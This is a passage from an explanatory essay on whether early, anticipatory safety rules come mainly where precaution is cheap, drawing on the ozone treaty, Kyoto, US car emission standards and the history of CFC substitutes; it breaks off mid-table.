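# Do safety rules come early only when precaution is cheap?

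## What early safety rules are, and what precaution costs

Safety rules are requirements that governments, funding bodies and professions place on an activity to reduce the harm it may do. Most are adopted after the harm has happened. The *Titanic* sank in April 1912 with lifeboat places for about half of the people on board, and in January 1914 governments agreed the first international convention on safety at sea, which required places for everyone. A smaller number are *anticipatory rules*, which an authority adopts before anyone has shown that the harm they target occurs. An anticipatory rule must be either binding or followed by most of the people it addresses, so guidelines without the force of law can count.

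A rule is anticipatory if it appears before there is evidence that the harm has happened in the world, though a theory, a laboratory result or a well-argued worry may already exist. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes environmental and safety regulation as often stuck in "catch-up mode", regulating products that are already in use on a large scale. A rule that comes late in a product's life can still be anticipatory if the suspicion about the product is new.

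Three examples date from between 1969 and 1987. One is the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other ozone-depleting chemicals. Governments signed it in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989.

In July 1974, a group of leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976.

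The Apollo quarantine isolated astronauts and lunar samples to prevent back contamination, the transfer of harmful organisms to Earth from another celestial body. NASA first quarantined a returning crew in July 1969, after Apollo 11, and ended the practice in 1971, after Apollo 14.

One explanation for early safety rules is that they arose where precaution cost little or where there was a *substitute*, meaning another product or method that serves the same use with less of the risk. This explanation is relevant to proposals to slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, because people disagree about what slowing it would cost. To judge the explanation, we need to be clear about what counts as a cost and who bears it.

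### The parts of the cost

The *cost of precaution* is everything people give up to reduce a risk. Compliance spending, the most visible part, covers equipment, staff, testing, and record-keeping. Delay is the loss when a benefit arrives later. Forgone benefit is the value of uses that never happen because the rule forbids them or makes them too expensive. Competitive loss is what a firm or country loses to rivals that do not take the same precaution.

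In its guidelines for economic analysis, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) separates compliance cost, which the regulated firm pays, from social cost, which is everything society gives up because of a regulation. The EPA counts reduced output, poorer product quality, delayed adoption of new equipment and the time displaced workers spend looking for jobs among the social costs.

The loss from reduced output is easy to overlook. When a rule makes each unit more expensive to produce, the price rises and some people stop buying. Those buyers valued the product at more than it used to cost to make, and the value they lose doesn't appear in any firm's accounts. Multiplying the compliance cost per unit by the old sales volume overstates the spending, because firms now sell fewer units, and still omits the loss to the people who stopped buying.

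Competitive loss is harder to classify as a social cost. EPA discusses competitiveness mainly as a separate economic impact and warns analysts against confusing transfers with costs. When a regulated firm loses a sale to an unregulated one, much of the loss is offset, for the world as a whole, by somebody else's gain. That gain doesn't offset any of the loss for the firm itself, or for a government that fears a foreign rival.

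The total cost of a precaution can differ widely from the cost to whoever decides on it. Firms may pass their compliance spending on to customers, and a legislature can impose a requirement that costs its own members nothing. The *perceived cost* is what decision-makers believe, rightly or wrongly, when they decide, that a precaution will cost them. A *forecast cost* is a prediction made before a rule takes effect, and a *realised cost* is what people measure afterwards. Only perceived cost can explain why somebody adopted a rule, because decision-makers do not yet know the realised cost.

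### When precaution pays

A simple test compares the harm that a precaution can be expected to prevent with what it costs. Let *p* be the chance of harm, *H* the size of the harm, *e* the share of the risk that the precaution removes and *C* the cost of the precaution. Then:

**Act if p × H × e > C.**

An earlier, legal version of this test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, in which Judge Learned Hand (1947) had to decide whether a barge owner was at fault because the attendant had been ashore for 21 hours when the barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (*P*), the gravity of the injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is liable if *B* is less than *P* times *L*. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* restates the rule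 in terms of the expected harm that the neglected precaution would have avoided, and *e* makes the same adjustment in the formula above.

The barge case shows why *e* is needed. Hand saw no reason to think the attendant could have stopped the barge from breaking loose, because the men who checked the ropes would have ignored him. But if he had been on board, he would have found the leak and called the nearby tugs, which had pumps. His presence could have prevented the sinking but not the collision. Hand also counted more than wages in the burden, noting that an attendant "must go ashore at times".

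In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a regulator is considering restricting a new industrial solvent. Nobody has shown that the solvent does harm, but toxicologists put the chance of serious harm at 10 per cent (*p* = 0.1). The harm would amount to $2 billion (*H*), and the restriction would remove 80 per cent of the risk (*e* = 0.8). The expected harm removed is 0.1 × $2,000 million × 0.8 = $160 million. The table compares this with the cost of the restriction, first when factories have no substitute for the solvent and then when they have a tolerable one.

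| Invented figures, in $ million | No substitute | Substitute available |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance spending | 60 | 60 |
| Delay | 50 | 20 |
| Forgone benefit | 70 | 10 |
| Competitive loss | 20 | 20 |
| **Total cost, C** | **200** | **110** |
| Expected harm removed, p × H × e | 160 | 160 |
| Chance of harm above which acting pays | 12.5% | 6.9% |

The restriction passes the test with a substitute and fails without one, although the toxicology is the same in both columns. Without a substitute, it would fail even if the regulator left out competitive loss as a mere transfer.

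The bottom row matters most for anticipatory rules because it shows the chance of harm at which the precaution breaks even, *C* divided by *H* × *e*. The substitute lowers this break-even chance from 12.5 to 6.9 per cent. A cheaper precaution needs less evidence, so a regulator can justify it sooner. This is the reasoning behind the idea that rules come early where precaution is cheap.

A substitute with hazards of its own removes less of the total risk, which lowers *e* along with *C*. EPA tells analysts to exclude what firms spent on research before a regulation, because that money is gone either way, and to include research spending that the regulation brings about. A rule therefore costs less when a substitute is already available than when firms must still invent one. Regulators sometimes use *technology forcing*, setting a requirement that current technology cannot meet cheaply so that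 firms develop technology that can.

The solvent's manufacturer would refuse the restriction if it had to pay the whole $110 million but would suffer only 5 per cent of any harm, with the rest falling on workers and neighbours who could not prove what had made them ill. Its own expected saving would be $8 million. Even if it were certain that the solvent was harmful, it would still refuse, because its share of the $1,600 million in prevented harm would be only $80 million. An official who would take the blame for all of the harm but bear only a tenth of the cost would err in the other direction. That official would impose the restriction even without a substitute, when society as a whole would lose by it, because the official would be weighing $160 million of expected harm against $20 million of cost.

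The manufacturer's position is the more common one if *Social Control of Technological Risks* is right that innovation usually brings immediate benefits to identifiable people and delayed harms spread over many. The economists Gollier and Treich (2003) likewise concluded that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or in the face of global pollution. Time can separate those who pay for a precaution from those who benefit, just as ownership can. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) noted in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that political actors may delay without justification when the costs of a precaution are immediate and its benefits are in the distant future. Anyone claiming that rules come early when precaution is cheap therefore needs to specify for whom it is cheap.

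### Irreversible harm and the prospect of learning

The test treats the decision as final, but a regulator can often act now and reconsider later, which can change the answer.

In the example of the solvent with no substitute, suppose that a study will settle in five years whether the solvent is harmful. The restriction costs $40 million over those five years and $160 million after them (these numbers are also invented). Suppose first that exposure during the five years would do all of the damage and that nothing could undo it. Waiting for the study before acting would then prevent none of the harm. The regulator can instead restrict the solvent at once and lift the restriction if the study clears it. That plan costs $40 million for certain and a further $160 million with a probability of 10 per cent, or $56 million on average, and removes $160 million of expected harm. It therefore gains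 $104 million on average, whereas a permanent restriction would lose $40 million, so the freedom to lift the restriction is worth $144 million.

If the damage would begin only after the five years, the conclusion reverses, because the regulator loses nothing by waiting for the study and saves the first $40 million.

Economists call this kind of gain *quasi-option value*, or simply option value. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which credits the idea to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. In the solvent example, allowing the exposure is the irreversible commitment, so delaying it means restricting early. Sunstein bases a legal principle on the same reasoning. He argues that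 when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later.

Precaution can be irreversible too. The OECD mentions equipment that cannot be converted to another use, such as a fishing fleet. A factory that scraps its machinery to meet a rule cannot recover the money if the suspected harm turns out not to exist. Option value is a reason to prefer whichever choice is easier to undo, which is sometimes waiting.

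There is a further complication, which Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out mathematically. They consider a product that people consume in two periods, in amounts *c*₁ and *c*₂, and that may prove toxic. Damage depends on the accumulated stock, δ*c*₁ + *c*₂, where δ is the fraction of the first period's consumption that remains toxic, multiplied by an unknown intensity *x*. Society chooses *c*₁, learns something about *x* from research, and then chooses *c*₂, so as to maximise

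u(c₁) + E[ max E[ v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)) ] ],

where *u* and *v* measure welfare in the two periods, E is an expected value, and the inner maximum is over *c*₂.

The prospect of better research has two opposing effects on how much a society should consume in the first period. Better information later makes it efficient to postpone sacrifices until society knows whether they are necessary, which Gollier and colleagues call "learn then act". But a society that plans to adjust later also faces a larger risk in the second period, as seen from the first, and a cautious society cuts back early to prepare for it ("act then learn"). The second effect is larger only if *prudence*, the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, exceeds twice the society's aversion to risk. In symbols, −v‴/v″ must be greater than 2 × (−v″/v′). For the standard family of welfare functions with constant relative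 risk aversion γ, the two sides at wealth *w* are (γ + 1)/*w* and 2γ/*w*, so the condition reduces to γ < 1. Economists commonly assume that γ is one or more. Gollier and colleagues describe their conditions as restrictive but plausible.

The case for acting early is thus clearest when a harm eliminates later choices, as in the solvent example. When a harm builds up gradually and society can compensate by cutting back later, the chance to learn more may be a reason to wait.

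International law also takes cost into account. Under the version of the precautionary principle that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A French law of 1995, which Gollier and colleagues also quote, refers to measures "at an acceptable cost". Both texts lower the standard of proof for taking precautions but leave *C* unchanged.

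### Collingridge's dilemma

Option value depends on knowledge arriving while there is still time to use it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted that it would in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that a technology is easiest to control early, when too little is known about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

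In terms of the test, *C* is low while *p* and *H* are guesses, and it has risen by the time they are known. It rises because firms sink money into plant, customers adapt their habits to the technology, and the industry acquires defenders. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge also blamed competition between firms or countries, which narrows the range of options and weakens the critical judgement of those in charge. He recommended that society keep several technical options open, prefer technologies whose errors show up quickly and do little damage, and favour decisions with a low "control cost", his term for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision.

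The dilemma also exposes a weakness in the solvent example, where researchers learned the answer from a study while the restriction was in force. Many effects of a technology become visible only once people use it widely. A restriction that prevents this use may also prevent researchers from learning about those effects, which would remove much of the option value. Early action is easier to justify when researchers can study the hazard in a laboratory or a small trial.

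Experience since 1980 does not support the dilemma in its strictest form. *Social Control of Technological Risks* identifies groups of risks that societies have managed fairly well. Some new technologies do harm through familiar mechanisms, such as known pollutants, so knowledge is available early. Others, like civil aviation and nuclear power, consist of a limited number of facilities run by competent organisations, which can build in several layers of protection without knowing exactly what might fail. A third group is scientific research, including work on recombinant DNA. Very little was known about the risk of that work, but public funders and a small, closely connected community of scientists could control it. CFCs are among the article's harder cases because scientists discovered how they damage ozone only in the 1970s, when the chemicals were already in large-scale use.

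Even in a weaker form, the dilemma makes it harder to test whether cheap precaution explains early rules. If control is generally cheaper at the start, early rules will tend to be cheap whatever people's reasons for adopting them, so a list of cheap early rules doesn't show that low cost led people to adopt them. Better evidence comes from cases where people took an expensive precaution early or turned down a cheap one.

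## Three explanations of why some rules come early

Some writers hold that authorities act early where precaution is already cheap. Others hold that a rule can bring the cost down, so the precaution looks cheap only in hindsight. A third view is that the total cost matters less than who pays it, who gains and how frightened people are. Supporters of each view can find evidence in the history of the ozone treaty.

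### Cheap precaution comes first

Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* compares the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Ozone-depleting chemicals and greenhouse gases both come from many countries and stay in the atmosphere for a long time, so no country can solve either problem alone. The United States campaigned for the ozone treaty, which the Senate approved unanimously, but never ratified Kyoto. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that would harm the American economy or set no limits for developing countries.

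Sunstein's explanation is that American decision-makers thought Montreal a bargain and Kyoto a bad deal. The table gives the estimates he cites.

| $ billion | Benefits | Costs | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal: US, if all parties comply | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal: US, if it acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Montreal: world | 1,131 | 235 | about 900 |
| Kyoto: US, if all parties comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
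| Kyoto: US, if it acts alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |
| Kyoto: world | 96 | 338 or 217 | −242 or about −120 |

The American figures for Montreal are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars. The lower world cost for Kyoto subtracts what Eastern European countries would earn by selling emission permits.

The American figures for Montreal come from the EPA, which projected more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls and 200,000 with a 50 per cent cut in CFCs. Its total is so large partly because it used a low discount rate, which reduced the value of distant benefits only slightly. The world figures build on a 1997 Canadian study and stop at 2060, which helps explain why the world appears to gain less than the United States does alone. That study came out ten years after the treaty, so it cannot show what negotiators believed in 1987.

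The Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who estimated that the treaty would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, partly because it placed no limits on China, India and other developing countries. Their estimate of the cost to the United States ranged from $91 billion, if all countries could trade emission permits, to $852 billion without effective trading. Other forecasts also varied widely. An early Clinton administration analysis predicted that the average family's energy bill would rise by $70 to $110 a year, while an industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household. Sunstein considers the industry figure wildly inflated but notes that it was widely publicized, which matters because his argument depends on the perceived cost.

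He thinks senators needed only a rough sense of the stakes, and does not claim that they worked from such figures. But formal analysis seems to have had a direct effect within the Reagan administration. The White House budget office was sceptical of strict controls on CFCs, while the EPA favoured them. The President's Council of Economic Advisers then found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, on either the industry's estimate or the EPA's.

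Other countries' positions also fit the explanation. When the United States first supported international controls in 1983, it asked other governments to ban CFCs in aerosol sprays. It had banned most such uses itself in 1978, so the treaty it wanted would have cost Americans almost nothing. Britain, which earned foreign exchange by exporting CFCs, resisted. On climate change, Britain supported controls and the United States resisted, but Sunstein points out that the Kyoto targets Britain and Germany accepted required little of them. By 1997 British emissions were already 5 per cent below their 1990 level, and German emissions were 10 per cent below because the East German economy had collapsed after reunification.

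Sunstein's figures complicate his argument, because swapping the two treaties' costs to the United States would not change which one brought a net gain. At Kyoto's cost of $325 billion, Montreal would still have brought a net gain of more than $3 trillion. Kyoto would still have made a loss at Montreal's cost of $21 billion, because its expected benefits were only $12 billion. Inflation between 1985 and 1990 is far too small to change either result. The treaties therefore differed more in their benefits than in their costs, and the comparison is weaker evidence for the importance of cheap precaution than it first appears. Sunstein could reply that cost also has a political effect. He writes that Montreal's low expected cost reduced public and private resistance. A bill of $325 billion might have aroused fierce opposition, however large the benefits.

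The benefit figures for Kyoto are also open to challenge. In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Orszag and Dinan agree that perceived costs and benefits influence whether a country joins a treaty, but they object that the estimates turn a small chance of catastrophe into a modest, certain loss. A government that saw emission cuts as insurance against catastrophe might consider Kyoto's costs worth paying even if it didn't think they were any lower.

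*National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta 2002) summarises a more general version of the cheap-precaution explanation, which the two political scientists first published in 1994. They sort states by how vulnerable they are to a form of pollution and by how much it costs them to reduce it (their abatement cost). They expect *pushers*, which have high vulnerability and low costs, to demand strict international rules, and *draggers*, which have low vulnerability and high costs, to resist them. *Bystanders*, with low vulnerability and low costs, and *intermediates*, with high vulnerability and high costs, should take positions between those two. If technological progress reduces abatement costs, draggers and intermediates should begin to accept stricter rules.

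Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory has a mixed record. On ozone, they found that most countries behaved as predicted and that falling costs made them more willing to accept strict rules. But their grid classified the United States as an intermediate and West Germany as a dragger, and both supported large reductions by the end of the negotiations. On acid rain, only the pushers behaved as expected, while most other states did little. When Rowlands applied the theory to climate policy, it correctly predicted the responses of 11 out of 24 countries. Random guessing among his three kinds of response would have got about eight right.

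Kawashima's interviews about climate policy in five countries fit the theory less well. People she interviewed in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan said political leaders had pushed for emissions cuts regardless of the scientific evidence or the cost. Some critics have proposed a simpler theory based on abatement cost alone. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta reply that it could not explain why any country accepts a costly remedy. Their own theory therefore requires only that precaution be cheap relative to the danger.

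The way the United States regulated CFCs at home is more direct evidence. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, describes how Congress first restricted "nonessential uses", those with readily available substitutes, and left the others until later. The early restrictions cost businesses and consumers little or nothing. In Pielke's view, politicians could defend them whatever scientists later discovered, so they did not have to settle the science first. He concludes that "Once a technological fix is available, the politics become much easier."

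This comparison avoids the main weakness of the one between Montreal and Kyoto. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage to ozone whether it escapes from spray cans or refrigerators, so preventing its release brings the same benefit. But the cost of doing without CFCs varied by use, and regulators began with the uses that people could most easily give up. They acted before anyone had measured damage to the ozone layer, which makes the aerosol ban a clearer example of an anticipatory rule than the Montreal Protocol.

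### Rules make precaution cheap

Pielke also believes that the threat of regulation encouraged companies to look for substitutes. He quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who compared ozone policy to the chicken-and-egg problem. She wrote that there could be no substitutes without regulation, but many people thought there could be no regulation without the promise of substitutes. Historians disagree about whether regulation or substitutes came first for CFCs, but the order is clear for American cars.

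Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, describe technology forcing as a way to make producers bear costs that would otherwise fall on others. It also gives companies a reason to develop a cheap substitute that might otherwise never appear. Johnson, in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, cites a 1970 article by Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, who argued that individual buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars. A manufacturer that spent heavily on cleaner exhaust would therefore lose sales to those that did not. As long as this was true, no company had much reason to develop a better device, and the precaution would remain expensive.

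A standard that applies to every manufacturer changes this. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) from 1975 model cars to be at least 90 per cent below 1970 levels. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, emphasises that the law set a target and let companies choose the technology. Regulators call this a performance standard. It specifies a result and a test, so companies can use cheaper ways of passing the test if they have them.

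The next requirement is a deadline that companies believe in. If they expect the government to give way, they can save money by doing nothing and declaring the target impossible. If the government never gives way, it may shut down an industry that has tried and failed to meet the standards. Congress therefore included what Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, calls a safety valve, which let the head of the EPA suspend the standards for only one year. He had to find that the manufacturer had made every good-faith effort to comply, that effective technology was not available in time, and that a delay was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare. National Academy of Sciences studies also had to support the finding on technology.

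The regulator can use the safety valve properly only if it knows what companies can achieve, and companies have an interest in understating this. Vinsel notes that the carmakers also knew little about one another's progress, because a legal settlement had barred them since 1969 from sharing research on emission controls. Between 1972 and 1975 the EPA did its own technical assessments, held hearings, and subpoenaed some of the evidence.

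Most of the evidence concerned the catalytic converter, an exhaust canister in which metals such as platinum turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. Volvo applied for a suspension in March 1972, and Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and International Harvester soon followed. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, rejected all five applications that May. The four American companies appealed, and in February 1973 a federal court ordered him to reconsider. The judges thought wrongly refusing a delay would be riskier than wrongly granting one, because a refusal might harm jobs and the economy.

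Ruckelshaus published his new decision on 11 April 1973, and the text appears in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). Every manufacturer had told him that catalysts were not ready. Chrysler added that many would fail on the road, exposing the company to recalls and warranty claims. Ford and General Motors were less pessimistic and proposed interim standards for California that they said would require catalysts on every model sold there.

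He suspended the full standards for a year and set two interim standards, a strict one for California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, and a looser one for everywhere else. He could instead have required catalysts on all 1975 cars or given the industry another year without them.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with no emission controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
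| Federal standard for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim standard for 1975, outside California | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim standard for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original standard for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Ruckelshaus expected that manufacturers could meet the looser standard on most models by modifying their engines, but that every new passenger car in California would need a catalyst. The companies would have a year of limited production to deal with shortages of parts, inaccurate machining and faulty assembly before they equipped the whole fleet. The plan also let manufacturers compete over the technology. Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, intended to sell models with new types of engine that produced lower emissions without a catalyst.

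Catalysts also needed a change in fuel, because the lead then added to petrol would have ruined them. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* describes the rules the EPA introduced in 1974, which required unleaded petrol in new cars with converters. No carmaker could have arranged this alone, which is another reason a rule can make a precaution cheaper than it would be for a single company acting voluntarily.

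The policy produced the technology, but late. *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, from MECA, the trade association for emission-control manufacturers, credits the industry with meeting the interim standards by the mid-1970s and says that Congress and the EPA delayed the final ones. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* is less favourable about the Act as a whole, describing missed standards, postponed deadlines and enforcement held up by court cases. Gerard and Lave compare the emission standards with a 1969 government mandate for airbags and argue that the results of such a policy depend strongly on how regulators carry it out. American law did not require airbags in all new cars until the late 1990s.

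The car standards are good evidence that a rule can bring a technology into use when buyers would not have demanded it. They are weaker evidence about cost, since a converter that works may still be expensive. They also came after the harm had appeared. Johnson describes air quality regulation as a reaction to existing pollution, and California had been trying to control smog for years before 1970. Legislators may be more willing to impose a requirement of unknown cost when they can see the harm than when they only suspect it.

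The case does undermine the cheap-precaution explanation's assumption that legislators wait for a substitute. According to MECA, members of Congress knew that the necessary technology did not exist, yet the Act passed with strong support from both parties. A defender of the explanation could answer that the safety valve limited the consequences of being wrong, and that Congress might have refused a 90 per cent reduction with no possibility of delay.

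In other industries Congress accepted a larger risk. The Act allowed states to close a factory or power station that failed to meet a limit, even if there was no practical way to meet it, and the Supreme Court upheld this power in *Union Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Johnson reports that around 1980 power companies had commercially viable scrubbers that removed about 90 per cent of the sulphur from their exhaust gases.

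Johnson also thinks that Collingridge exaggerated how hard it is to change an established technology. By 1970 Americans had depended on cars for half a century, and carmakers had invested heavily in conventional engines. Yet over the following decades engineers redesigned how cars burn fuel, increasingly with the help of computers, and she says nobody at the time had foreseen this. On her account, a society that misses the early chance to change a technology cheaply can sometimes create another one later.

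Sunstein describes a similar mechanism in his history of the ozone treaty, writing that the American restrictions of the 1970s gave domestic companies a strong incentive to innovate and left them with less to lose from an international agreement. The low cost that the United States expected in 1987 may therefore have resulted partly from its own earlier restrictions. If so, the history supports both explanations, with cheap precaution accounting for the aerosol ban and technology forcing for some of what followed.

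### Total cost is not decisive

Both explanations so far treat cost as a single sum that a country or government weighs. Dietz, Marchiori and Tavoni (2013), in *Domestic politics and the formation of international environmental agreements*, criticise most economic theory about treaties for doing the same. They argue that it assumes governments respond to national totals and leaves out lobbying by groups with a special interest in the outcome.

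The political scientist James Q. Wilson developed an influential classification of policies, based on whether a few people or many receive the benefits and whether a few or many bear the costs. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, stresses that Wilson was classifying changes in policy, so a new rule's category depends on how it would alter the existing distribution of benefits and costs.

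Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* illustrates the four combinations of concentrated and widely spread costs and benefits. When a few people gain and a few others lose, as in telecommunications policy, organised groups fight each other in *interest-group politics*. When a few gain and the costs are spread widely, as with spending on rivers and harbours, the result is *client politics*, and the few usually get what they want because nobody else has much reason to object. When both benefits and costs are spread widely, as with increases in welfare payments, the result is *majoritarian politics*. Wilson used the term *entrepreneurial politics* for cases where many people gain a little and a few lose a lot, such as the closing of a tax loophole. The losers have a strong reason to organise, so somebody has to rouse the many who would benefit.

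Wilson tested his ideas by sending students to study government agencies in the late 1970s, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. He doubted the popular theory that industries "capture" the agencies that regulate them. One participant recalls in The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012) that Wilson asked for information about costs and benefits without saying what he expected to find. This made the students less likely to shape their case studies to fit his theory.

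Precautionary rules tend to belong to entrepreneurial politics, because a few producers pay and a large, scattered public benefits. The total cost may then be a poor guide to whether a rule passes. For example, if the government spread the cost of a $300 million precaution over 100 million households, each would pay $3 and hardly anyone would complain. If two companies split the whole cost, each would face a loss of $150 million and would spend a great deal to prevent the rule. A much more expensive precaution could pass easily if its cost were spread widely.

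A comment below Pielke's essay quotes Pieter Winsemius, a former Dutch environment minister, as saying that only 38 companies in the world made CFCs and that "you can put them all in one room." A group that small can also organise to block regulation, and for some years the American producers, led by DuPont, the largest of them, resisted it. In 1986 DuPont changed its position and supported international limits. Sunstein suggests that the company was worried about its reputation, earned little from CFCs and expected to profit from selling their replacements. It also wanted as many countries as possible to join the treaty, so that production would not move to those outside.

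In Wilson's terms, DuPont had moved from the few who would pay to the few who might gain. This could have happened without any fall in the total cost of replacing CFCs. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta noticed the same effect among states, which favoured stricter rules on ozone and acid rain when their industries hoped to sell the technology for reducing pollution.

Public fear could also lead to early rules, whatever they cost. Ozone loss threatened to cause skin cancer, which is easy to imagine, and campaigners could describe the ozone layer as a shield that was wearing away. After scientists raised the alarm in 1974, American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, before any federal ban. Sunstein attributes this partly to the vividness of the danger, but he also points out that spray cans were not central to daily life, so people could stop buying them with little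 hardship. He finds nothing comparable for climate change, where a similar reduction in risk would require much greater sacrifices.

Fear is a less convincing explanation for the treaty. Pielke cites a poll taken in December 1987 and January 1988, after the Montreal Protocol was signed but before the Senate approved it. Ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of Americans expressed serious concern about it. Newspapers published few articles on the subject between 1977 and 1985. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 drew attention to the issue, but most people were apparently more concerned about problems such as contaminated tap water.

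The sociologist Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, rejects Sunstein's account of how the United States reached its position, arguing that cost-benefit analysis was not decisive. A coalition of atmospheric scientists and officials from the EPA, NASA, the State Department and other bodies pressed for strict controls and prevailed despite long resistance from the White House. American producers, who already faced restrictions at home, wanted their European competitors to face them too. In Europe, the German Greens entered parliament for the first time, and other governments outmanoeuvred Britain. On this view, the treaty depended on alliances and luck, and could easily have failed even with the same costs and benefits.

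Grundmann and Sunstein rely on *Ozone Diplomacy*, the memoir of the American negotiator Richard Benedick. Benedick describes the coalition and the White House's resistance, and calls the study by the Council of Economic Advisers a "major break". The two accounts are easier to reconcile than Grundmann suggests, because a determined coalition could have used a favourable study to win an argument it had started for other reasons. Grundmann also concedes that replacing CFCs was less difficult than industry had claimed. He criticises the idea that officials chose the treaty by weighing its costs and benefits, but this doesn't rule out that the coalition would have lost if replacing CFCs had cost much more.

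Magraw, in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, makes a related objection about Kyoto. He was a US government official from 1992 to 2001, and in his experience no generally accepted cost-benefit analysis strongly influenced American climate policy. Government agencies had different duties and values, and approached such analysis differently. He attributes the rejection of Kyoto to bitter partisanship, a Congress hostile to regulation and, under President George W. Bush, close ties with the oil industry and a dislike of international agreements. When one of Magraw's staff asked Bush in 2001 why he would not sign Kyoto, Bush reportedly answered that it "wouldn't be cool".

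Several of Magraw's reasons are themselves about cost. An oil company opposes limits on emissions because they would cost it money, and legislators from coal-producing states have similar concerns. These reasons are better evidence for Wilson's emphasis on who pays than for the view that cost was unimportant. Other explanations don't involve cost. Hovi, Sprinz and Bang interviewed 26 participants and observers about why the United States stayed out of Kyoto. One possibility they examined was that negotiators had thought the Senate was bluffing when it passed its 1997 resolution.

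An explanation based on the distribution of gains and losses, fear and political skill can fit almost any outcome after the event, because a historian can nearly always find a group that gained or an official who was unusually persuasive. To test it fairly, a historian has to identify who would gain and who would lose before looking at what happened.

### What each explanation predicts

All three explanations fit the cases in which authorities adopted a cheap precaution early and kept it, so those cases can't show which is right. The explanations differ on the order in which rules and substitutes appear, what happens when costs rise, and expensive early precautions. The containment buildings around nuclear reactors and the repair of computer systems before the year 2000 may be examples of such expensive precautions.

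| | Cheap precaution comes first | Rules make precaution cheap | Total cost is not decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When do substitutes appear?** | Before the rule, or soon enough that decision-makers can count on them | After the rule, or after a believable threat of one | Before or after; they matter mainly if they change who gains and who loses |
| **What happens when a cheap precaution becomes costly?** | Authorities weaken or abandon it, unless evidence of the danger has grown | Authorities keep the target, perhaps with a later deadline, and companies look for cheaper methods | It survives if the cost is widely spread or the public is still afraid, and fails if a few organised groups have to pay |
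| **Do people ever take costly precautions early?** | Rarely, and only when the expected harm is very large | Yes, when authorities expect the requirement to bring the cost down | Yes, when those who decide do not pay or when fear is strong; organised opponents may also defeat cheap precautions |

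## Did CFC substitutes come before the rules?

Substitutes came before the rules for spray cans, but not for most refrigerators and air conditioners. CFCs served several industries, and governments restricted one use years before the others, so the question has to be answered separately for each use.

Companies first sold CFCs in 1928 as refrigerator coolants, to replace poisonous or flammable chemicals. CFCs consist of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, do not burn or corrode metal, and are cheap to make. Manufacturers later used them to propel sprays, blow plastic foam and clean metal and electronic parts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that the stability of CFCs was also a danger. Because almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, they would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine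 atom could then destroy many ozone molecules.

The table shows the history of the rules alongside the history of the substitutes. HFC-134a is a chlorine-free coolant that became the leading replacement for CFCs in refrigeration.

| Date | Science and rules | Work on substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | Chemists can soon name about two dozen similar molecules that would harm ozone less |
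| 1975–1978 | Oregon bans CFC aerosols; Congress legislates in 1977, and a federal ban follows in 1978 | Consumer companies drop CFC sprays; DuPont identifies HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 |
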